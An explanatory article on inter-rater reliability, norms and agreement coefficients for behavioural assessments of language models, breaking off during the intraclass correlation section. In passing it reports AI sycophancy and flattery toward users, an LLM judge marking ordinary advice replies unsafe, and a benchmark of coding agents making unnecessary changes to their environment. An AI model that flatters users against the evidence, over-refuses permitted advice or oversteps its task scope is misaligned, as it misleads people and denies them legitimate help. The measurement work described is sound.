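# Rater agreement and reference ranges in behavioural assessments of language models

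## What is scored, who scores it, and what reliability and norms mean

A behavioural assessment of a language model scores how the model tends to act, such as how readily it flatters users or how often it gives way when they disagree. Unlike capability tests, which a program can usually mark against an answer key, most behavioural assessments need a person or another model to read and judge the responses. The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the model being assessed.

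Researchers have borrowed most of their tools for this problem from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several hundred such borrowings and treats two principles as fundamental. These are reliability, which is whether a test gives consistent results, and validity, which is whether it captures the construct, the tendency its designers want to measure. For a language model, the review uses "construct" to mean a regular pattern in the model's responses and makes no claim about an inner state. A further principle is standardisation, which gives a raw score meaning by comparing it with the scores of a representative group.

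### From a scenario to a profile

Suppose a team wants to measure flattery, defined narrowly as agreeing with a user against the evidence. The team writes 20 scenarios, including one in which a user pastes in the results of a trial in which a food supplement had no effect, says that the supplement obviously works, and asks for confirmation. The model under assessment (the target model) replies, and the team saves the exchange as a transcript. Three raters then score the reply using a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. The reply scores 0 if the model sticks to the evidence and 10 if it endorses the user's claim without reservation, and the rubric describes the steps in between.

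The raters give this transcript 6, 7 and 8, for a mean of 7. They rate the other 19 transcripts the same way, and the average of all 60 ratings, 4.2, is the model's flattery score. The scenarios, the rubric and the averaging rule together make up the instrument. If the team also scored caution and resistance to pressure, the three averages would form the model's profile.

Real assessments follow the same steps as this invented example. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) collected about 10,000 conversations in which people consulted a chatbot before making one of 30 kinds of decision. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each transcript and rated on scales from 1 to 9 how far the chatbot agreed with the person and how flattering it was. Research assistants answered the same questions for a random subset, and their ratings correlated highly with the model's.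 For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 20 user prompts and sampled five replies to each prompt from each of 25 models, 2,500 replies in all. Three LLM judges (language models that act as raters) rated the replies, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. A panel of 151 people rated a subset of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Some pipelines also automate the conversation. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and another scores the transcript.

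Two instruments can use the same label for different behaviours. Conlon and Schwardmann treat flattery as a matter of tone, the opposite of being critical, and score agreement separately. The invented instrument uses "flattery" for something closer to their agreement scale, with the added condition that the user is wrong. Such instruments can rank the same models differently without any rater making a mistake.

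### Questionnaires and rated behaviour

A model can also be profiled with a self-report questionnaire. The questionnaire presents statements such as "I tend to agree with users even when they are mistaken", the model picks a number from 1 to 5, and a fixed key turns the answers into a score. This takes less work than rating behaviour, and no rater takes part, so rater disagreement cannot arise. Rating behaviour makes the measurement depend on the raters' judgement, though scoring with fixed scripts can partly avoid this. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, profiled the temperament of ten small models almost entirely by keyword counts and similar rules. Such rules suit some behaviours better than others, and Ye and colleagues note that scoring by word lists handles nuance poorly.

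Questionnaires save effort, but their answers may not predict how a model behaves. Ye and colleagues note that some models favour whichever option is labelled "A", some agree with both a statement and its reverse, and many drift towards socially desirable answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' questionnaire profiles with their behaviour in tasks that probed risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, and found that even leading models failed to act in line with the traits they reported. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made the comparison fairer to self-report by deriving each behavioural scenario from a questionnaire statement. Across 25 models and four traits, self-report scores still often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour.

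The gap between self-report and behaviour may not be uniform. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes the match between them as selective, and investigates whether it depends on how specific the questionnaire is, whether the questions and the task share one conversation, and how the experimenter gives the model a persona. A specific questionnaire might work for a particular purpose, but for now anyone who wants to know whether a model flatters has to rely on raters to judge transcripts.

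### Observed score, true score and error

If the team runs the flattery instrument on the same model twice, the two scores will rarely match. The model may word its replies differently, and a rater who gave a 6 on Monday may give a 7 on Thursday. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical treatment of such variation, writes every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

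The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines the true score as the average a test taker would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel forms of the test. For the flattery instrument, this would be the average over endless repetitions with fresh replies from the model, fresh scenarios of the same kind and fresh raters from the same pool. Error is the difference between one actual result and that average. A true score can still be wrong in the everyday sense, because if every rater in the pool mistakes politeness for flattery, the average includes that mistake.

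Nobody can observe T for a single model, but researchers can estimate how widely it varies across many models. As long as errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to true differences:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Suppose the team scores a large number of models and finds a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a variance of 2.25. From repeated runs, the team estimates that error contributes 0.81 of this. That leaves a true variance of 1.44 and a reliability of 1.44 / 2.25 = 0.64, so a little over a third of the variance among the models' scores is noise. The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance, here 0.9 points, and it gives the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. The true score of a model with an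 observed 4.2 could plausibly be between about 2.4 and 6.0.

Even a high reliability coefficient leaves a wide margin of error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives the example of a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is still about 1.6 points, so two models less than roughly 3 points apart may swap places on a repeat test.

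E also combines variation from several sources. The chapter lists four main ones: the wording of the prompt, the randomness with which models generate text, disagreement among raters, and the choice of test items. Each has to be reduced in a different way. Writing 20 more scenarios, for example, does little to reduce the flattery instrument's error if most of it comes from the raters.

Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If the team keeps the same raters and the same error variance of 0.81 but scores only successive versions of one developer's model, the standard deviation of the true scores might be 0.6. The true variance then falls to 0.36 and the reliability to 0.31, although the instrument has not changed. With language models, it is also not obvious what the population is. Ye and colleagues observe that many studies treat one model as a population, prompting it with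 many personas or rephrased items and computing reliability across the answers. High reliability in such a study shows that the items give consistent results within that model, but not that the instrument can distinguish between models, which a comparison of models requires.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

Stanford AIMS Lab uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable because it is consistent. Raters can also be consistently wrong.

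All three flattery raters might give higher marks to warm, chatty replies, whether or not the replies give in on the facts, and still agree closely with one another and repeat their scores on a second reading. Because some models are consistently warmer than others, the resulting score differences count towards Var(T) rather than Var(E), and the reliability coefficient may well rise. The team then has a decent measure of warmth that is labelled flattery. A constant error does less damage. If the raters add two points to every model's score, the variances and the ranking don't change, and only statements about how much a model flatters are wrong. According to the Stanford chapter, reliability analysis of LLM judges detects only random error, and high agreement between two judges is no defence against a bias they share.

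Contreras built a questionnaire about tendencies peculiar to language models, such as excessive refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and 25 models each answered every item 30 times. The 100 items kept after selection formed five scales, all with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. Alpha measures how far the items of a scale rise and fall together, and .93 is high by usual standards. Yet the average correlation between the models' scale scores and human ratings of their replies was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain such a low correlation, because Contreras estimated that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the scale. Verbosity came closest to that range, at .40, but with 25 models even that interval included zero.

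Unreliable ratings limit how strong a correlation a validity study can find, so a score has to be reasonably reliable before anyone can show that it is valid. But even a very high reliability coefficient is not evidence about what an instrument measures. NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use, so it is not a fixed property of the instrument. A flattery score, for example, might be good enough to pick out transcripts for a closer look but unfit for ranking products.

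### Usual scores and acceptable scores

Even if the 4.2 is both reliable and valid, it is still hard to know whether 4.2 is a lot. One way to interpret it is to compare it with the scores of other models, as in "higher than 90% of models". Measurement specialists call this a norm-referenced interpretation, and the distribution of those scores is the norm. Another way is to compare the model's conduct with a defined domain of behaviour, as in "flatters in more than 5% of the cases where the user is wrong". This is called a criterion-referenced interpretation.

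The distinction between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced interpretation goes back to a 1963 article by the psychologist Robert Glaser, which James Popham revisits in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees, which made sense because the air force had a limited number of places to fill. After the war he worked on teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the maximum. Comparing students with one another then gave teachers no useful information, so Glaser proposed interpreting each score in relation to the skill or body of knowledge that the test covered. Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from 250 difficult words. A pupil who spells 90% of them correctly might be at the 78th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other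 pupils did. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations and never tests, since one set of results can support both kinds of interpretation.

The two readings can lead to very different conclusions on the flattery instrument. Suppose model A scores 10 on eight scenarios and 0 on the other twelve, while model B scores 4 on all twenty. Both average 4.0, so they have the same percentile rank. But if the team counts any transcript with a score of 6 or more as flattery, model A flatters in 40% of scenarios and model B in none. Glaser's problem of bunched scores could also recur. If developers trained models to flatter less until nearly every model scored below 1, those just above and just below the 90th percentile would hardly differ.

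A percentile needs a reference population, a defined set of models that the norm represents. NCME uses the term "user norms" for statistics on a group that doesn't represent a well-defined population, such as everyone who happened to take a test in a certain period. Many tables of model scores fit that description. A statement about rates needs a clear account of the situations that the scenarios represent and a cut score, the point on the scale where the interpretation changes. With 20 scenarios, a single transcript is 5% of the total, so one disputed rating can move a model across the cut score.

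Neither reading establishes what conduct is acceptable. A reference range, as used in medical laboratory reports, is the interval that contains a stated central share of the population, often 95%. A score inside it is common, but common behaviour may be bad. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, which is unremarkable on a norm-referenced reading. Yet the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

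The study's results make it less obvious that this is too much. On average, conversations with this chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A version prompted to be more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not reverse it. The study covers short conversations about economic decisions, so it does not show that flattery is harmless to someone in a mental health crisis. But it does show why a cut score for acceptable flattery has to be based on a judgement about consequences in a given use, not on the distribution of scores across models. Expert intuition about harm may be a poor substitute for evidence when making that judgement.

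### Why agreement comes first

A reference range for flattery would be based on ratings, so any errors in the ratings would affect the range. Random error makes it too wide. With the figures above, and assuming a bell-shaped distribution, the central 95% of observed scores runs from about 1.1 to 6.9. The true scores have a standard deviation of only 1.2, so their central 95% runs from about 1.6 to 6.4. A model with a true score of 6.6 is therefore unusual, but its observed score would, on average, fall inside the published range. The range would miss more of these models if the ratings had more random error.

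Leniency or harshness that raters share shifts the whole reference range. Suppose the three original raters score two points higher than most people would. A year later, three raters without that habit give a new model 1.0. The model looks abnormally resistant to flattery compared with the published range, but the original raters would have given it 3.0, an ordinary score. Adding more models to the reference group would not help, because the original raters would score those models two points higher too.

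Agreement between raters also limits which norms are worth building. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, using 236 ratings of 73 responses by five people. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average kappa between pairs of raters was .58 for whether a response was sycophantic, but only .21 for how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5. This evidence is thin, because the raters were not independent of the author and the .58 average leaves out one of the ten pairs. Unweighted kappa also treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which can make graded scores look less reliable than they are. Still, a team with similar raters would have better grounds for reporting how often models are sycophantic than for publishing a range of graded sycophancy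 scores.

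## Agreement on yes-or-no and category ratings, and the problem of rare behaviours

When raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is flattering, the simplest measure of agreement is how often they give the same answer. This measure is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If one reply in twenty is flattering, two raters who answer "no" every time without reading anything agree perfectly. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients to discount this kind of agreement, but for rare behaviours the same ratings can look nearly perfect on one coefficient and mediocre on another.

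### One set of ratings, five figures

Suppose two raters read the same 200 transcripts and mark each one as flattering or not.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater A: no | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts on which the raters match, (4 + 184) / 200 = .94.

Cohen's kappa compares this share with the agreement expected from two raters who answer independently of each other but keep their own yes rates. With A_o for observed agreement and A_e for expected agreement:

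kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Each rater says yes to 5% of the transcripts. If they rated independently at that rate, they would both say yes to .05 × .05 = .0025 of the transcripts and both say no to .95 × .95 = .9025, so A_e is .905. Kappa is (.94 − .905) / (1 − .905) = .37, because the raters' agreement exceeds chance agreement by .035 out of a possible .095.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

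alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement D_o is .06. To get the expected disagreement D_e, the analyst pools all 400 ratings (20 yes, 380 no) and works out how often two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ. This is 2 × 20 × 380 / (400 × 399) = .095, which gives an alpha of .37. Alpha almost equals kappa here because the two raters have the same yes rate.

AC1 keeps kappa's formula but replaces A_e. Kilem Gwet made the case for it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He assumes that raters are certain about some transcripts and guess yes or no with equal probability on the rest. Chance agreement can happen only where at least one rater guesses, and it happens there half the time. Nobody can see which transcripts those are, so Gwet estimates their share as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average yes rate. This equals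 1 when yes and no are equally common and shrinks towards 0 as one answer becomes rare. In the example it is 4 × .05 × .95 = .19, so chance agreement is half of that, .095, and AC1 is (.94 − .095) / (1 − .095) = .93.

Positive agreement ignores the transcripts that both raters marked no. The raters gave 20 yes ratings between them, and 8 of those were for transcripts that the other rater also marked yes, so positive agreement is 8 / 20 = .40. The same calculation for no ratings gives .97.

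Kappa and AC1 are so far apart because they divide the same 6% disagreement by different numbers. Kappa equals 1 − .06 / .095, and AC1 equals 1 − .06 / .905. Kappa's divisor is the disagreement that independent raters would produce, which is small when nearly every rating is a "no", while AC1's divisor is close to 1. If half of all ratings were "yes", both divisors would be .50 and the two coefficients would be equal.

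The right figure depends on how the team plans to use the ratings. If it only wants to report how often the model flatters, the two raters' yes rates matter most, and both are 5%. If it wants to pull out the flattering transcripts for closer study, the positive agreement of .40 matters more, because a different rater would pick a mostly different set. Kappa and alpha help show whether the ratings separate flattering transcripts from the others well enough to correlate with other measures. Percent agreement and AC1 suit routine quality checks, where nearly every item should pass and the team wants to know how often a second check would change the outcome.

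### More raters, more categories and missing ratings

Most assessments have more than two raters, and some have gaps in the ratings. The coefficients handle this differently.

| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Raters | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | Two, or an average over pairs | Incomplete pairs drop out |
| Cohen's kappa | Independent raters, each with their own label rates | The same two throughout | Transcripts with one rating drop out |
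| Weighted kappa | As for Cohen's kappa, with larger penalties for larger gaps | The same two throughout | Transcripts with one rating drop out |
| Fleiss' kappa | Independent raters who share the pooled label rates | Two or more, who may change between transcripts | The standard form needs equally many ratings per transcript |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from the pool of all ratings | Two or more | Every transcript with at least two ratings counts |
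| Gwet's AC1 | Coin flips on an estimated share of transcripts | Two or more | General versions allow gaps |

Fleiss' kappa uses the proportion of rater pairs that agree on each transcript. If r raters label a transcript and r_k of them choose category k, this proportion is the sum of r_k(r_k − 1) over the categories, divided by r(r − 1). For two yes ratings and one no, it is 2 / 6, because one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement, A_o, is the average of this proportion over transcripts. Chance agreement, A_e, is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

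For two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which differs from Cohen's kappa only in using one yes rate for both raters. The two coefficients give different values when one rater says yes more often than the other. If rater A alone had said yes in all 12 disagreements above, pi would stay at .37 but Cohen's kappa would rise to .38, so the raters would score slightly higher because they disagreed about how common flattery is. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) first used Cohen's kappa to compare LLM judges with people, then switched to Scott's pi because of theoretical objections to kappa.

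Weighted kappa is meant for ordered categories, such as a scale from 1 to 5 for how sycophantic a reply is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share)

The sums run over all pairs of categories, and w is the penalty for each pair. With quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 when one rater gives a 3 and the other a 4, and 16 when one gives a 1 and the other a 5. The *Granularity Gap* figure of .21 for graded sycophancy is unweighted. Quadratic weights bring the coefficient close to the intraclass correlation, the usual statistic for numerical scores. The choice of weights can change the result a good deal, so the team should choose them before looking at the ratings.

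Alpha is the most flexible of these. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), it accepts any number of raters and categories, any type of scale, incomplete data and samples of any size. However, it does not correct for bias in which ratings are missing. If raters skip the transcripts they find unclear, alpha measures their agreement only on the easy ones. For more than two categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's chance term as the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over the K categories, divided by K − 1, and notes that this term cannot exceed .5.

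### Six LLM judges on six safety criteria

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same split between coefficients in real ratings. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 queries about overt harms such as violence. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team also translated everything into five other languages. The agreement between judges in English was:

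| Criterion | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: overlap | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −.04 | 92.0% | .60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | .19 | 90.2% | .78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | .40 | 95.5% | .90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | .13 | 80.6% | .52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | .54 | 77.2% | .52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | .19 | 53.8% | .03 |

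The judges' helpfulness ratings matched about 90% of the time for both advice and overt harm queries, but alpha was .19 for advice and .78 for overt harm. These figures imply that the rarer answer made up roughly 7% of the helpfulness ratings for advice and a third of them for overt harm. Chance alone could therefore produce close to 90% agreement on advice queries, but would be unlikely to do so on overt harm queries.

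Agreement is lowest on the safety question for advice, where alpha is slightly below zero in all six languages. One judge probably accounts for much of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly marked them safe. Five of the 15 pairs of judges include Haiku. If the other ten pairs agreed 98% of the time, the Haiku pairs would have to agree only about a quarter of the time for the average to be 74%. This looks more like a dispute about what "safe" means than random error. Readers can tell the two apart from a table of agreement for each pair of judges, but not from a single alpha for all six.

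Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave a reply the same verdict in all six languages. Command-A's safety verdicts on the advice replies overlapped 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of .09. Those two numbers imply that Command-A gave the rarer verdict only about 13 times in 1,800 ratings. When it gave that verdict in one language, it gave the same reply that verdict in another language about one time in ten. GPT-4o mini called every advice reply safe in every language, so its overlap was 100%. Its alpha is undefined because the formula divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when all verdicts are the same.

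The paper concludes that high overlap on these questions reflects how common one answer was, and it recommends reporting overlap and alpha together. The evidence is limited because one model wrote all the replies, no person labelled them, and none of the six judges is a leading model by late-2026 standards. Some alphas also rest on very few ratings. Refusals of advice queries were so rare that alpha ranged from .05 in Telugu to .60 in Arabic and Hindi while overlap stayed above 99%. The published French and Farsi rows for advice are identical to the last digit, presumably because of a copying error.

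### The dispute over AC1

Many researchers who rate AI outputs have responded to low kappas by changing the coefficient. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 to compare human and LLM judgements of search results, because kappa fell towards zero wherever nearly all documents had the same label. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also uses AC1, for an LLM judge that codes negotiation behaviour. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because, by design, most items in its validation sets have the same right answer.

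Defenders of AC1 argue that two raters who match on 94% of transcripts are plainly rating well, and that a coefficient of .37 hides this. They often cite *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored and which compared the two coefficients on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients. There is also a statistical argument for AC1, since *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

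Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate would disagree. AC1 therefore rises with skew when percent agreement stays fixed, even though skew makes chance agreement more likely. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −.11 and AC1 is .76. In the flattery example, suppose the raters never said yes to the same transcript, leaving 10 yes-no, 10 no-yes and 180 no-no. AC1 would still be .89. At these yes rates it can only range from .89 to 1, which also helps to explain why it varies so little between samples.

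The disagreement is over whether skewed ratings show that raters rarely guessed. Gwet's AC1 formula assumes that when a heavy majority of ratings are "no", raters were mostly certain. That is reasonable for attentive raters and easy items. But raters who say "no" whenever they are unsure produce the same skew, and AC1 then counts their matching guesses as informed agreement.

The best evidence in favour of AC1 is an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew every right answer. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings that varied in difficulty, number of categories and skew. They defined true reliability as agreement minus lucky agreement, which they estimated as twice the rate at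 which raters agreed on a wrong answer. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, with a squared correlation of .84. AC1 came next at .72, and kappa, pi and alpha tied for last at .31. When the right answers went from an even split to a 99-to-1 split, average kappa dropped from .37 to .04, although true reliability hardly changed (.55 and .56).

This result depends on the definition of reliability. Zhao and colleagues count the share of items on which raters agree for good reason. By that measure reliability did not fall, because the raters saw the bars equally well in both conditions. With a 99-to-1 split, however, even a modest error rate on the common answer produces more mistaken uses of the rare answer than correct ones. Someone who uses the ratings to find the rare cases would get mostly errors, and kappa's fall reflects this.

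For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaviour by coding agents, Do, Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 200 agent runs and compared the majority label with three LLM judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human label in 98% of runs on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, and Gemini 3 Flash matched it in 92.5%, yet kappa was −.01 for both. Do and colleagues attribute such values largely to the rarity of violations. But if the published figures all describe the same 200 runs, they imply that people found only one violation, every judge missed it, and all 14 runs that Gemini 3 Flash flagged were false alarms. AC1 for Gemini 3 Flash would then be .92. One violation is far too few to show that the judges cannot detect violations, but the sample contains no evidence that they can, and the benchmark uses Gemini 3 Flash to measure violations.

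*Multi-Label Agreement* describes the chance term in every such coefficient as a baseline derived from a model of how raters behave, rather than an observed quantity. On that view, replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured. AC1 alone is a poor summary for rare behaviours, where an assessment is useful because it finds the few positive cases. Publishing the two-by-two table of counts lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

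### When true labels exist

All these coefficients treat the raters as equals. When one set of labels is known to be right, for example because the team planted the flattery itself, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for measuring how often the judge is correct instead of measuring agreement. Correcting for chance adds nothing in that case.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, has the same weakness as percent agreement. If rater A's labels in the example were the truth, rater B would be 94% accurate, and a judge that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the judge labels "yes", which is 4 / 10 = .40 for rater B. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it labels "no", which is 184 / 190 = .97. Rater B's balanced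 accuracy is therefore .68, compared with .50 for the judge that always answers "no". When positives and negatives are equally common, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal, so plain accuracy is good enough.

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, derive their preference from what a judge does to a measured rate. If a model's true rate of some behaviour is x, the judge will report

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

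The reported gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so ranking judges by either measure gives the same order. In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons with three judges and five models, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking the models. For plain accuracy the figure was 68%, and the difference grew as the behaviour became rarer.

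The best judge for comparing models may still be a poor one for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (.81 against .75), and judge B has the higher accuracy (.90 against .85). Both would overstate the violation rate, A at 19.6% and B at 11.6%. False alarms also add sampling noise, which offsets A's advantage in comparing models. For models near this violation rate, the expected gap divided by its standard error is about the same for both judges. The argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which the paper acknowledges may not hold when a judge favours models related to it.

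True labels are rarely available for tendencies such as flattery. The closest substitute is usually a majority vote among human raters, and its quality is limited by how much the raters agree.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

The flattery example has only 200 transcripts, so its agreement estimates are imprecise. The standard large-sample formula gives kappa a 95% confidence interval from about .09 to .65. The interval for positive agreement is about as wide, roughly .13 to .67, because at least one rater answered yes for only 16 transcripts. Ten times as many transcripts with the same proportions would narrow the interval for kappa to about .28 to .46.

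The number of positive cases matters more than the total. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, planned for 59 scans, a sample size from a published table for testing kappa against a value of .50. A team that rated 59 transcripts for flattery, with a yes rate of 5%, would expect about three flattering transcripts.

Software can also produce intervals that are too narrow or wrong. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the variance formula widely used with Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) points out that the usual estimators account for the choice of subjects but not the choice of raters. The resulting intervals apply only to new transcripts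 scored by the same two people.

Bootstrapping is a practical alternative. A program draws transcripts at random with replacement, recalculates the coefficient, repeats this several thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If several transcripts come from one scenario, the program should draw whole scenarios, since replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few positive cases, because many of the samples will contain almost none.

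### Rating more of the rare cases

A team can get more positive cases without rating thousands of transcripts by oversampling those likely to show the behaviour. Suppose it has 10,000 transcripts, and a quick filter, such as a keyword search or a small model, flags 1,000 as possibly flattering. Two raters then score a random 200 of the flagged transcripts and a random 200 of the rest.

| | Both yes | Split | Both no | Each stands for |
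|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200 rated) | 80 | 30 | 90 | 5 transcripts |
| Not flagged (200 rated) | 1 | 6 | 193 | 45 transcripts |

If the disagreements again divide evenly between the raters, the 400 unweighted ratings give a yes rate of 25%, a kappa of .76 and positive agreement of .82. These figures describe an artificial sample in which half the transcripts came through the filter. To estimate the figures for the original 10,000, the team weights each rated transcript by the number of transcripts it represents. This gives 445 transcripts that both raters marked yes, 420 on which they disagreed and 9,135 that both marked no. The yes rate drops to 6.6%, kappa to .66 and positive agreement to .68.

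After weighting, the seven unflagged transcripts that received a yes represent 315 of the 865 transcripts with at least one yes, so one more or one fewer would visibly change the result. The interval must therefore come from a method that accounts for the two groups, such as a bootstrap that resamples each separately. Leaving out the unflagged group would be worse, because the team would learn nothing about the flattery its filter misses, which is likely to be the subtle kind that raters disagree about.

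Collot and colleagues warn that adding rare cases artificially shifts the distribution of a test set. Changing the proportion of positives doesn't affect sensitivity and specificity, but changing the kind of positives does. If the cases are added using a filter that finds only blatant flattery, every judge will look more sensitive than it is.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a coefficient using the bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from .21 to .40 are "fair", .41 to .60 "moderate", .61 to .80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. They made the bands for kappa, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, applies them to AC1. It calls agreement "substantial" in its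 surgery category, where annotators matched on 83% of quality checks and AC1 was .782. If each check had two possible outcomes, those figures imply a Scott's pi of about .23, which would be "fair". Vach and Gerke object to applying the bands to AC1.

The thresholds of .667 and .80 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least .80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between .667 and .80. These thresholds are conventions about how much error to tolerate and are not mathematically derived.

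A fixed kappa threshold is also much harder to meet for rare behaviours. When half of the transcripts are flattering, two raters can disagree on 20 out of 200 and still reach a kappa of .80. At a 5% yes rate, they can disagree on only three. With AC1, every pair of raters would meet the same threshold at that rate, since even raters who never agree on a flattering transcript score .89. A team that needs a pass mark would do better to base it on how it will use the ratings. For example, it could require the interval for positive agreement to stay above .70 before anyone uses individual yes ratings to select transcripts.

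## Agreement on numerical scores, and how many raters and scenarios are needed

For numerical scores, such as flattery rated from 0 to 10, researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The ICC has several forms, and the same ratings can give 1.00 on one form and .56 on another.

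### Two raters who differ by two points

Suppose two raters score five transcripts for flattery.

| Transcript | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |

The raters rank the transcripts in the same order, but B always scores two points higher. The team can use either rater's scores to pick the most flattering transcripts for closer study. But the number of transcripts that score 6 or more depends on the rater, since A finds one and B finds three.

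The usual model treats each rating as an overall mean plus a transcript effect, a rater effect and an error. Each part has a variance. V_t measures how much the transcripts differ, V_r how much the raters' average levels differ, and V_e everything else, including one rater's particular reaction to one transcript. The two main forms of the ICC differ only in whether V_r counts as error:

consistency ICC = V_t / (V_t + V_e)

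absolute-agreement ICC = V_t / (V_t + V_r + V_e)

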